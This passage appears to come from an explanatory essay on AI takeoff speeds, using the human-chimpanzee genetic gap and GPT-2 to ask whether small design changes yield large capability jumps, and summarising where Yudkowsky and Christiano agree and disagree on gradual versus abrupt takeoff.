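A small change to a design can make a learner much more capable, so developers can't assume that a small edit will have a small effect. The human case and the GPT-2 settings both support this. Machines built like brains are also somewhat unlikely to get stuck between the ape and human levels, since natural selection crossed that range without an obvious slowdown.

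The size of the genetic difference doesn't show how fast AI would cross the same gap. The human step took 6 million years, which is sudden only by the standards of evolution. For a machine, the time would depend on how long it takes to train and test each version. It would also depend on whether the machine already had something equivalent to the rest of an ape's brain, because without that, the 27-kilobyte list of differences would be no help to its developer.

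Yudkowsky and Christiano could therefore agree about the genetics and still disagree about AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their debate, explains that Christiano calls a change gradual if the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. That would still be far faster than any growth in history, and Christiano puts the chance of something more abrupt at about one in three. They mainly disagree about whether developers will find improvements steadily or stumble on a few large ones, and the amount of genetic information separating humans from chimpanzees hardly bears on that.

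The list also stops at humans, so it can't show how much harder it would be to go beyond them. Food and the birth canal may have limited our ancestors' brains, but neither would limit a machine, and a data centre can draw as much power as its owners can buy.
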